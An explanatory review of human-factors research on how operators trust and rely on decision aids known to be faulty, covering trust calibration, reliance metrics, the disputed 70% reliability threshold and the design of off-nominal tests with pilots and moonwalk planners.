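# Relying on decision-support automation that is known to be inaccurate: off-nominal tests, trust and situation awareness

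## Faulty aids, trust and situation awareness: the basic ideas

Decision-support automation is software or equipment that computes, displays or recommends options while a person makes the final decision. Examples include a flight computer that gives a pilot a way around a storm and a driver's navigation app. All such aids use models of the world, such as a map or a formula for fuel use, and the models are sometimes wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked what happens when operators fail to notice an error. In other cases, operators know about the error and have to do the job anyway.

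Márquez (2007), in her Massachusetts Institute of Technology doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Collaboration*, gave the example of an astronaut walking on the Moon. A route planner predicts that the astronaut should have 50% of the oxygen left at a certain point in the walk, but the gauge shows 40%. Nobody can repair the planner on the spot.

If the tank was full at the start, the astronaut has used 60% of the oxygen where the planner allowed for 50%, which is a fifth more than planned. The astronaut can't tell why from the gauge. The ground already covered may have been steeper than the map showed, in which case the planner's estimate for the way home may still be about right. Or the planner may underestimate the effort of every slope, in which case that estimate is wrong too. So the astronaut knows that there is a fault and roughly how large it has been so far, but not how far to trust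 the planner's next estimate.

Márquez expected errors like this to be common, especially in the early stages of exploration. The planner's predictions all depend on terrain data, which will be coarse or incomplete for the first people to walk somewhere. Engineers call an aid "brittle" when its coded rules cannot adapt to conditions its designers did not foresee.

People may keep a faulty aid switched on partly because working without it can be worse. In 1971 the Apollo 14 astronauts Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell went looking for the rim of Cone Crater with a paper map, lost track of where they were and tired themselves out on slopes they had not expected. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, a later article on the same planner, Cummings, Marquez and Roy (2011) add that crude oxygen estimates and inaccurate maps cut some Apollo walks short. They also note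 that expert maritime planners spent minutes on a simple routing problem that an algorithm solved in seconds. Moreover, a fault seldom affects everything an aid calculates. If only the oxygen formula is wrong, the distances are as accurate as they were before.

None of this proves that a faulty aid is better than no aid, so keeping one has to be justified in each case. Márquez describes an experiment by Chen and Pritchett in which pilots had to divert an aircraft in an emergency. Pilots whose computer aid had no ready-made plan loaded did worst. Those who adopted a ready-made plan did best, but not significantly better than pilots who used only paper charts.

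### Announced faults, hidden faults and average error

Conditions are nominal when everything goes according to plan and procedure, and off-nominal otherwise. In *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, Foyle and Hooey (2003) apply the second term to anything from small deviations that happen all the time in real operations to the catastrophic failure of a system. NASA warns in its software engineering handbook that engineers often treat off-nominal behaviour as an afterthought, so project documents are vague about how the system should react.

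Foyle and Hooey define an off-nominal scenario as one in which the unexpected occurs. This definition is ambiguous, because an event can depart from the plan without surprising the operator. The oxygen shortfall, for example, is off-nominal whether or not somebody warned the astronaut about it. People tend to confuse three situations that differ in what the operator knew beforehand.

An announced fault is one that operators hear about before they start. For example, before people planned moonwalk routes, Márquez told them that "something is wrong with the cost functions", the formulas that calculate each route's cost, and showed them graphs of the expected and observed costs.

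Operators have to discover an unannounced fault for themselves. In one well-known case, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Operators may also know that an aid is imperfect on average without knowing whether it is wrong at a given moment. Foyle and Hooey describe an electronic map that shows pilots the other traffic on an airport's surface, but some aircraft never appear on it because of gaps in surveillance. A pilot who knows about the gaps still cannot tell from an empty stretch of map whether the taxiway is clear.

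The distinction matters because the operator's job differs. Cummings and colleagues say that an operator in uncertain terrain must recognise that the aid's picture no longer matches the world, and then decide whether to keep using the aid. When a fault is announced, the operator has little left to recognise and mainly has to make the decision about use. An operator given only a general warning about average error must still do both. The Royal Majesty's crew never reached the decision about use, so the accident is evidence about monitoring and provides very little evidence about how they would have handled a navigation system they knew to be broken. One situation can also turn into another, as when the astronaut's fault was unannounced until the astronaut looked at the gauge.

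### Trust and reliance

An astronaut's trust in the planner is different from their use of it. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, what the operator does with the output.

Lee and See took from social psychology a model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Operators may also rely on an aid without trusting it, as an astronaut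 with no other map probably would with a planner they distrust. Inferring trust from reliance therefore requires guessing how much these other factors influenced the operator.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capability and distrust when it falls short. They use the term functional specificity for how closely trust follows the separate functions of a system. For an announced fault, this may matter more than the overall level of trust. The astronaut should doubt the oxygen forecast but continue to believe the distances. An astronaut who trusts the whole planner somewhat less has adjusted in the right direction on average, but still trusts the forecast too much and now trusts the distances too little.

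Good calibration also does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell an aid's right outputs from its wrong ones case by case. Suppose an aid makes ten recommendations, eight of them right, and the operator knows this rate exactly. If the operator matches that rate by accepting eight of the ten at random, those eight will include on average 1.6 of the two wrong ones, so well-calibrated trust gives little protection against the aid's errors.

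The usual names for these failures, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance. Lee and See's example is the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew them into the ground. Disuse is neglecting an aid that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and that many result from designers ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, if a danger is present in one case in a thousand, and an alarm catches it every time but also goes off in 1% of the safe cases, a thousand cases will produce about eleven alarms, of which one is real. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will sooner or later ignore a real one.

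They also call it abuse when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. A manager who gives staff a planner with known errors and tells them to be careful comes fairly close to this.

To call reliance on automation misuse or disuse, we need a standard for how much reliance would have been right. That standard is obvious when an autopilot is about to hit the ground, but someone has to work it out when an automated planner's oxygen figures are off by a fifth.

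Automation bias and complacency are two ways people come to misuse an aid. Automation bias is following an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Márquez recounts a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots re-planned flights with a computer's help and tended to accept inferior routes it generated, possibly because they explored fewer alternatives once they had seen its suggestion. The bias produces errors of commission, where a person acts on the output despite evidence against it (the astronaut continues with the plan although the gauge contradicts it), and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. Complacency is checking the aid too little because it has worked so far, as when a ship's officer stops comparing the navigation display with a second source after a month without trouble.

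Telling operators about a fault should remove their reason for complacency. It is less clear whether it also prevents automation bias, because a route already on the screen is still the easiest one to choose, even for operators who have been told that the planning software makes calculation errors.

### Situation awareness

To work around a fault, operators need some grasp of what is going on, or situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard account, from 1995, divides this into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what comes next. The astronaut who reads 40% on the gauge and remembers that the planned figure was 50% has perceived the relevant elements. Understanding them means recognizing that the walk is using oxygen faster than planned, so the planner's later figures are suspect. Projection means judging whether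 40% is enough to get back.

An announcement that the models are wrong gives the operator some understanding, but the operator still has to look at the gauge and work out the return trip. Márquez suggests that people lose situation awareness when they do not understand how and why the automation arrived at its solution, and she regards situation awareness as crucial for devising a workaround when the automation fails. That link is plausible but hard to test, because situation awareness is not visible. Researchers measure it directly, by asking operators what they know, or indirectly, by inferring it from how they act.

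### How much of the work the aid does

If understanding depends on how a solution came about, it should matter who produced it. The level of automation is how much of a task the aid does, and the most widely cited scale for it has ten steps. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version below in 2000.

| Step | What the computer does |
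|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines |
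| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

Márquez's route planner could work in two ways, both near the lower end of the scale. In what she calls passive automation, the aid only computes and displays. The person draws a route point by point, and the planner calculates its cost. In what she calls active automation, the aid proposes a solution. The person picks one point that the route must pass through, and the planner fills in the lowest-cost path on either side of it.

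Márquez assigns these arrangements to steps 2 and 4. Step 4 fits well enough, but step 2 fits only loosely because her passive planner offers no alternatives and only evaluates routes that people devise themselves. She recognised this difficulty and criticised the scale for omitting the help that automation can give with analysis.

Passive automation allows sensitivity analysis, which means changing a candidate solution to see how the result changes. A planner might move one point of a route so that it goes around the foot of a hill instead of over it, and watch the oxygen figure change. People who do this many times may learn which kinds of ground take more oxygen to cross, and they can still use that knowledge when the figures become unreliable. With active automation they can still try different points and compare the results, but they get less practice at shaping a route.

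An error in the oxygen formula is also harder to spot when the aid proposes the route than when it only computes the route's oxygen use. When the aid only computes, a person has devised the route and can check the wrong figure against their own sense of a sensible route. When the aid proposes, the wrong formula has also determined where the route goes.

### The question

Warning people that an aid is wrong could help them use it well, by lowering their trust in the faulty part and leading them to use better sources, such as the gauge. But it could also make no difference to what they do, or make them less willing to use the parts of the aid that still work.

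When people know that an aid is faulty, the quality of the route they submit does not alone show how well they understood the fault. They may submit a poor route because they trusted the aid too much, discarded its good information along with the bad, or misread the terrain, or because the problem was too hard for anyone without accurate figures. Someone who understood nothing about the fault could still submit a good route because of practice or an easy map. Telling these explanations apart requires a carefully designed test and, often, direct questions about what people understood.

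## Working out how much an operator should rely on a faulty aid

How much an operator should rely on an aid depends on how the aid goes wrong and how well the operator would do without it. This is easiest to work out for a systematic error, which the aid makes the same way every time.

### Systematic errors

Suppose an astronaut has time to walk to only one of two equally interesting rocks. A route planner calculates oxygen use as 1 unit per metre of flat ground and 1.5 units per metre uphill. Path A is 1,000 m of flat ground and uses 1,000 units. Path B has 400 m of flat ground and 350 m uphill, so it uses 400 + 350 × 1.5 = 925 units. The planner therefore recommends B.

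Suppose walking uphill takes more oxygen than the planner assumes. If it takes c units per metre, path B uses 400 + 350c units, which is less than path A's 1,000 as long as c is below about 1.71. At 1.7, path B uses 995 units, so it is still the better choice even though the planner's figure is 70 units too low. At 2.5, path B uses 1,275 units, and an astronaut who follows the recommendation uses 275 units more than on path A.

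An astronaut who knows only that the planner's uphill cost is wrong can't tell whether to take path B. If the planner overestimates that cost, B is even better than it looks. If it underestimates the cost, the recommendation is still right unless the true cost is more than about 14% above the planner's figure. Operators therefore need to know the direction and size of an error. Márquez's moonwalk participants could get some idea of both from her graphs of expected and observed costs.

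How much operators should rely on the figures also depends on what they use them for. Suppose that every kind of ground takes a fifth more oxygen than the planner's figures show. Path A then takes 1,200 units and path B 1,110, so B is still better, as it would be for a uniform percentage error of any size. But if the astronaut has only 1,100 units, that is too little for either path, although by the planner's figures it is enough for both. The astronaut can rely on this planner to choose between the rocks but not to decide whether to set out.

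Operators will often know the size of an error only roughly. Suppose the astronaut thinks the true uphill cost is either 1.7 or 2.5. Choosing A wastes 5 units if the cost is 1.7, and choosing B wastes 275 units if it is 2.5. A wastes less on average unless the chance of 2.5 is below about 2%, so the astronaut should reject the planner's recommendation even if it is probably right.

### Errors that vary from case to case

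With many aids, operators know roughly how often the aid is wrong but not when. Suppose an aid recommends one of two options and is right 60% of the time. Let a be the share of its right advice that the operator accepts, and r the share of its wrong advice that the operator rejects. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right option, so

team accuracy = 0.6a + 0.4r

An operator who accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 70% of the wrong advice gets 82% of cases right. If the operator rejects only 40% of the wrong advice, accuracy falls to 70%, which is worse than having no aid for an operator who would score 75% alone. To match that 75% with the aid, the operator would have to reject 52.5% of the wrong advice (r = 0.525).

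An operator who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts both at the same rate, so r = 1 − a and accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2a. Such an operator does best by accepting all the advice, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Accepting 60% of the advice at random, to match the aid's success rate, gives only 52%.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) uses a simpler benchmark, which compares the aid's chance of success with the operator's own. Operators over-trust the aid when they think it is better at the task than they are but it is actually worse. Participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and at each checkpoint they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and the researchers designed the images so that people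 would be right more than 75% of the time on average. By this benchmark, participants should have used automatic inspection until the weather turned bad, then checked the images themselves.

Operators who must choose between the aid and their own judgement before seeing the aid's answer should rely on the aid only if it is more accurate than they are. This rule is too strict when they can see the answer first. Someone who scores 75% alone would have to ignore an aid that is 60% accurate, even though they could reach 82% with it if they caught enough of its errors.

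How they could do so becomes clearer if we look at when the person and the aid disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for this, on the assumption that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's:

accuracy = hp + h(1 − p)(1 − f) + (1 − h)pt

The person's accuracy when working alone is h, and the aid's accuracy is p. The person switches to the aid's answer in a share t of the cases where only the aid is right, and in a share f of the cases where only the person is right. In 100 cases with h = 0.75 and p = 0.6, both are right in 45, only the person is right in 30, only the aid is right in 15, and both are wrong in 10. So when they disagree, the person is right twice as often as the aid and should keep their own answer unless something about the case favours the aid. *Beyond AI advice* finds that when the aid is more accurate than the person, people generally do better by accepting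 more of its advice.

### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

Researchers commonly define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that these definitions lead to contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI aid did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. The definitions also depend on hindsight. An operator who accepts advice that has a 95% chance of being right has made a good decision, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

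Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that the operator follows the aid when its recommendation differs from their own. They compare the operator's score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the aid and always following the person. The benchmark is the score of an imaginary rational operator who sees the same information, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right given that information, and always picks the better one.

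Real operators can fall short of the benchmark because they follow the aid too often or too seldom, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. To separate these causes, Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational operator would score if required to follow the aid exactly as often as the real operator did. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and the discrimination loss is this score minus the real operator's.

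We can apply this to the operator who scored 70% with the aid and would have scored 75% alone. Suppose the details of each case are enough to settle every disagreement correctly. In 100 cases, a rational operator would follow the aid only in the 15 disagreements where it is right, and would score 90. The real operator followed it in 23 disagreements, and it was right in 9 of them and wrong in 14. A rational operator who had to follow it 23 times would choose the 15 disagreements where it is right and 8 where it is wrong, and would score 82. So the real operator lost 8 points by following the aid too often and 12 by following it in the wrong cases.

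If a warning made the operator follow the aid in 15 of those 23 disagreements, chosen at random, the operator would rely on it exactly as often as the rational operator does. But the score would rise only from 70 to about 72.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than either the AI or people alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their results further. Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that participants followed the AI more often than a rational operator would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

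Their main estimates probably exaggerate the discrimination loss somewhat, because they assume that the details of each case fully predict its outcome. However, the conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this assumption.

Comparing the baseline with the benchmark can also show that an experiment was badly suited to its question. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. The AI was so much better at this than people that even participants who used its advice perfectly could hardly have done better than the AI alone, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline.

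*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of the difference between reliance and discrimination. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 67.8% of its right advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice, which gives an accuracy of 61.8%. With displays that revealed more of the AI's reasoning, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, and accuracy rose to 66.9%.

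People with the richer displays were hardly any better at telling the AI's right advice from its wrong advice. They accepted right advice about 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with about 12 for people with the plain display. They mostly accepted more of both, which helped because the AI was usually right. By the team-accuracy formula, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

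The method of Guo and colleagues requires researchers to know what each operator would have answered without the aid, which they can ask beforehand or estimate. The operator must also be choosing between the aid's answer and their own. The method therefore does not apply directly to route planning, where a person can redraw part of a recommended path, but researchers can still measure how much worse the chosen route is than the best available one.

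### Are aids below 70% reliability worse than none?

Human-factors researchers often cite a cut-off of about 70% accuracy for diagnostic aids, which judge the state of the world, such as whether a danger is present. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on these aids in 2007 and concluded that people tend to do worse with an aid than without one if its accuracy is below that level.

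Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain where the 70% figure came from. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid. In all the experiments, operators could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies with several reliability levels could score 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

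These scores depend heavily on sample size, because a small effect in a large study can count as 1 while a large effect in a small study counts as 0. Rein and colleagues therefore redid the analysis using effect sizes from 34 comparisons in 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that aids made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

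The kind of error probably matters as well as the number of errors. In one of the two studies, students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60% of the time. When the aid caught every event but gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong, performance fell by more than two standard deviations. When it never gave a false alarm but missed most events, one measure of performance fell by one standard deviation and another rose slightly, but neither change was significant.

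Even the percentage can depend on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are going to come too close. It passed the 65% mark if they counted the pairs of aircraft that it correctly ignored, and failed if they left those pairs out. Similarly, when a danger is rare, an alarm system can be right 99% of the time even though ten of every eleven alarms are false.

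Later experiments give the 70% rule mixed support. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their performance. People's use of the 60% aid was still close to the best possible, since such an aid deserves little weight. But they also gave little weight to the better aids, which deserved more, and so lost much of the potential benefit. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people with a fairly sensitive aid did little better than the least efficient statistical models for combining two sources of information, and were less efficient than pairs of people working together.

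Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, found a clear benefit just below the cut-off. They had 65 students watch engine gauges for failures while doing two other tasks. Some students had no alarm, and others had one that caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of the failures and never gave a false alarm. Students without an alarm noticed 73% of failures, while students with the 68.75% alarm caught 91% together with it.

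If students responded to every alarm, those with the worst alarm must have caught about 70% of the failures it missed, nearly as high a rate as students with no alarm. Those with the best alarm caught only about a third of the few it missed. So the worst alarm helped because the students kept watching the gauges themselves.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), aids that were right only 66% or 55% of the time also helped. The 110 participants were right in about 55% of cases before seeing the advice and in 67% to 78% afterwards, depending on the aid. Among the aids with 66% accuracy, people gained more when the aid's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. The 55% aid raised accuracy to 78%, as much as the best of the 66% aids. This makes sense for a choice between two options, because advice the operator knows to be wrong identifies the right answer. Each aid had only 21 to 23 users,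 so the exact differences are uncertain, but the results are hard to reconcile with a fixed accuracy threshold.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives another reason to expect the threshold to vary. It models people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. If λ is the amount of overlap, from 0 to 1, adding a weak AI changes the person's expected loss in proportion to 2λ − 1. A weak AI therefore increases the loss when the overlap is more than half, and an AI has to be more capable before it helps. For example, an astronaut who has studied a coarse map might take a planner's agreement as confirmation, although the planner uses the same map and misses the same ditch.

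Under the team-accuracy formula, the reliability above which an aid improves accuracy also depends on the operator. An operator who scores 75% alone, accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 40% of wrong advice is equally accurate with and without the aid when it is right 70% of the time. If the same operator rejects 70% of wrong advice, that threshold falls to 25%. A reliability below 70% is therefore a good reason to compare performance with and without the aid, but it doesn't prove that the aid lowers accuracy.

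### The cost of checking and of different errors

The calculations so far leave out what it takes to catch an aid's errors. Suppose that following wrong advice causes an average loss of 100 units, and that a check which always reveals the error causes a loss of 3. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, checking prevents an average loss of 5 units per case, which is more than the 3 units lost by checking. If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, checking prevents an average loss of only 2 units, so the operator should accept the advice and let some errors through. Accepting wrong advice therefore doesn't prove that an operator was complacent.

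In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, eye tracking showed that students with the worst alarm spent more and more time checking the gauges as the session went on, and less on a task that required them to keep a marker on target. Their average error in that task rose from about 118 to 127, while every other group improved. But they had started well ahead of the other groups and finished about level with them, so the extra checking did not leave them worse at the task than students with no alarm.

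People seem to check an aid less when it is more reliable. Schuler and Yang (2022), in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, combined data from eight sources on how often people follow an aid without checking. When the share of alarms that were real was 10 percentage points higher, the share people followed without checking was about 8 points higher. Whether this is the right adjustment depends on how much time and effort checking takes and how bad the errors are, which reliability figures do not include.

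Some errors are much worse than others. If missing a real emergency is 20 times as bad as sending an ambulance for nothing, a dispatcher should send one whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A dispatcher whose alarm is right one time in eleven should therefore respond to every alarm, even though ten of every eleven trips will be unnecessary.

Designers can consider these drawbacks when deciding how sensitive to make an alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved performance. They also warn that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

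## Designing an off-nominal test

Most of the calculations so far used an assumed rate at which operators catch an aid's errors. To measure this rate, researchers have to make the aid go wrong while people are using it. An aid can do very well in ordinary trials and still have weaknesses that appear only when there is a fault.

Hooey, Foyle and Andre (2000), in *Integration of Cockpit Displays for Surface Operations*, tested a set of NASA displays that guide pilots from the runway to the gate in poor visibility. The displays include a head-up display, a see-through screen that overlays the route on the captain's view outside, and an electronic map of the airport and its traffic. When everything worked, 18 airline crews taxied about 16% faster than they did with paper charts and radio instructions, and departures from the route fell from 22% of trials to none. But when another aircraft crossed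 their path and the map failed to show it, the crews began braking closer to the crossing than when they had no map. The pilots had apparently been using the map to decide where to look outside.

Foyle and Hooey drew on this experiment and a simpler taxiing simulation for their 2003 procedure. It has four steps: choosing which interactions to test, building events that test them, rating how disruptive each event is, and placing the events among the ordinary trials.

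### Choosing the events

Foyle and Hooey began with focus groups of experts and future users, who listed things that could go wrong and rated how critical each one was. The list covered four classes of interaction: with the environment, other people, other equipment, and the system under test when it fails.

They then looked for the psychological construct behind the critical examples. For instance, several worries on a list may stem from complacency, so a single event that reveals complacency can test them all. At this point they also decided what to measure, such as the time until the pilot brakes.

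Their disruptiveness rating of low, moderate or high takes two things into account. One is how much the event changes what participants do during the trial, such as where they look. The other is how much it affects later trials, for example by lowering trust in the system. The taxi experiments included an event from each class:

| Class | Event | What it tests | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
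| Environment | Stop lights appear unexpectedly across the taxiway | Situation awareness, and whether a display captures the pilot's attention | Moderate |
| Other people | A controller sends the aircraft to the wrong concourse | Complacency, and how thoroughly pilots process an instruction | Low |
| Other equipment | An aircraft that is missing from the map crosses in front | Complacency, trust and situation awareness | Moderate |
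| The system itself | The captain's head-up display shows a wrong route | Crew interaction and cross-checking between displays | High |

The wrong-concourse event got a low rating because controllers often amend their instructions in real life, and here the controller corrected the mistake after 45 seconds even if the pilots had said nothing. The stop lights forced pilots who saw them to brake hard, but those who missed them suffered no consequences and never found out they had missed them. The head-up display failure could start an argument because the first officer could not see what the captain was seeing. In one crew, the first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more.

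These ratings are estimates and can be wrong. Before the experiment, Hooey and colleagues expected the missing aircraft to lower pilots' trust in the map. Foyle and Hooey later rated the event as only moderately disruptive because the pilots had blamed the airport's surveillance system and continued to trust the map. A few practice runs with people who will not take part in the main test could reveal such mistakes early.

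Expert opinion also can't replace the test. Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2019) warn in their NASA guidance on testing cockpit displays, *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft*, that even experts greatly overestimate what people will notice.

Some recent work tries to make scenario-building more systematic. Schulmeyer and Fala (2025), in *Creating Scenarios for the Evaluation of Situational Awareness*, propose a toolbox of elements, such as system failures and environmental conditions, that researchers can combine into scenarios of a chosen difficulty. This could help researchers compare two displays fairly, which requires scenarios that are about equally hard. Schulmeyer (2026), in *Novel Data Driven Approach to Enhance Pilot Training on Situational Awareness*, then generated scenarios automatically with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly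 vary a set of candidates and keep the best ones. The 2025 toolbox draws on accident data and case studies, which are a good guide to familiar failures. But a new aid may fail in ways that have not yet caused an accident, so it still makes sense to ask future users what worries them.

### Placing the events among ordinary trials

Foyle and Hooey describe two opposite mistakes that they encountered in conversations with engineers. One engineer, who was developing a new system, worried that off-nominal events would "contaminate" the data from ordinary trials, and would accept them only on the last trial. Two others, who were developing systems that alert the user to a danger, did not want to waste simulator time on uneventful trials, so one included an alert in every trial and the other in about 90% of them.

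Keeping all off-nominal events for the last trial yields very little off-nominal data from each participant. Including an alert in nearly every trial yields plenty of data, but participants then wait for alerts, which they would not do at work.

Foyle and Hooey recommend making 80–90% of trials nominal, so two to four trials in a 20-trial test would contain an off-nominal event. Participants come to expect the system to work, so they divide their attention roughly as they would in normal use.

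The nominal trials also provide a baseline. If a pilot was taxiing normally just before an event, the researchers can be more confident that the event caused any change that followed. They can also measure the size of the change. For example, if pilots slow from 15 to 12 knots in a patch of fog, the fog has reduced their speed by 20%.

The range of 80–90% is a rule of thumb. Foyle, Newman and Hooey add in *Test and Evaluation of Visionic Systems* that the right share depends on the type and severity of the event. The experiment with 18 crews fell below that range, since only nine of each crew's 14 trials were nominal.

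Researchers can mix mildly or moderately disruptive events in with the ordinary trials, but they should exclude the trials that contain them when averaging normal performance. To save time, Foyle and Hooey sometimes put two events in one trial, with the milder one first so that it would interfere less with the other.

Whether participants should meet an event during training depends on whether they would otherwise know how to respond. In the simpler simulation, Foyle, Hooey and colleagues (2002), in *HUD Symbology for Surface Operations*, let 27 pilots practise with the stop lights because such lights are not standardised, and a pilot who saw them without knowing what they meant might not have braked. The pilots did not practise with an aircraft cutting across their path, because anyone would brake for that and practice would have spoiled the surprise. Foyle and Hooey think that pilots would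 start to watch for such crossings after more than two or three in a day. Each pilot met three, one with each display being compared, which is about the limit.

Highly disruptive events belong in a single final trial, so that they can't affect later ones. For the 18 crews, the head-up display failed at the last turn of their last trial, showing the route going straight on when the controller's instructions and the map both indicated a turn. Seven crews took the turn correctly, five left the route but recovered at once, and six carried on until the controller had to give them a new route. In the seven successful crews, the first officer had been reading the map and telling the captain about upcoming turns. Some of the other captains had ignored similar information from their first officers.

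### What one trial per person can show

A final trial provides only one data point per participant, or per crew if people work together. If 20 people each face a fault on their last trial and all of them notice it, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − 0.14)^20, or about 5%.

The upper bound on the miss rate falls slowly as the sample grows. Lowering it to 5% requires testing 59 people with no misses, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. The estimate is also imprecise when some people do miss the fault. Six of 18 crews (33%) followed the faulty head-up display until they needed a new route, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 59%.

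A final trial can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, and what participants do and say can suggest why it happened. But the trial usually provides too little evidence to show that an aid is safe or that one display is better than another.

### How often pilots miss unexpected events

Researchers can compensate for small samples by pooling many experiments. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 26 papers on pilots who met an unexpected event, nearly all in simulators. The events were all clearly detectable, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway. The analysis included only experiments in which nobody had trained the pilots for the event or hinted that it might happen. Overall, pilots missed 32% of the events.

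The miss rate varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Higher miss rate | | Lower miss rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unexpected event | 48% | Later events | 29% |
| Event inside the cockpit | 39% | Event outside the window | 29% |
| With a head-up display | 39% | Without one | 31% |
| With a highway-in-the-sky display | 45% | Without one | 22% |
| Wrong instruction sent only as text | 69% | Sent as text and by voice | 38% |

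A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned flight path as a road through the air. In these experiments it was on the instrument panel, so it probably kept pilots from looking out the window, where all the events in that comparison were visible. Text-only messages mainly made subtle mistakes harder to catch. When an instruction could be followed but was inappropriate, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway, pilots missed 85% of the errors with text alone and 50% with text and voice. When the instruction was impossible, such as a climb to an altitude below the current one, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

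Surprise made pilots more likely to miss events outside the window. They missed 50% of these when they were the first unexpected event of the experiment and 23% when they came later. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41% in both cases. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots are used to things going wrong on the instrument panel, so even the first such event surprised them less.

The pooled experiments differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one factor. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) analysed largely the same data in a journal article, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. They note that a highway-in-the-sky display was especially common in the experiments on first events outside the window, so surprise may account for less of the 50% than it appears to. Many experiments also used a single pilot, and a crew of two would probably miss fewer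 events.

The comparison is cleaner for the highway-in-the-sky display, because Wickens and colleagues included only first events outside the window. Pilots missed 55% of these with the display and 33% without it. Even a difference this large is hard to detect in one experiment, because with one trial per pilot, researchers would need about 80 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it.

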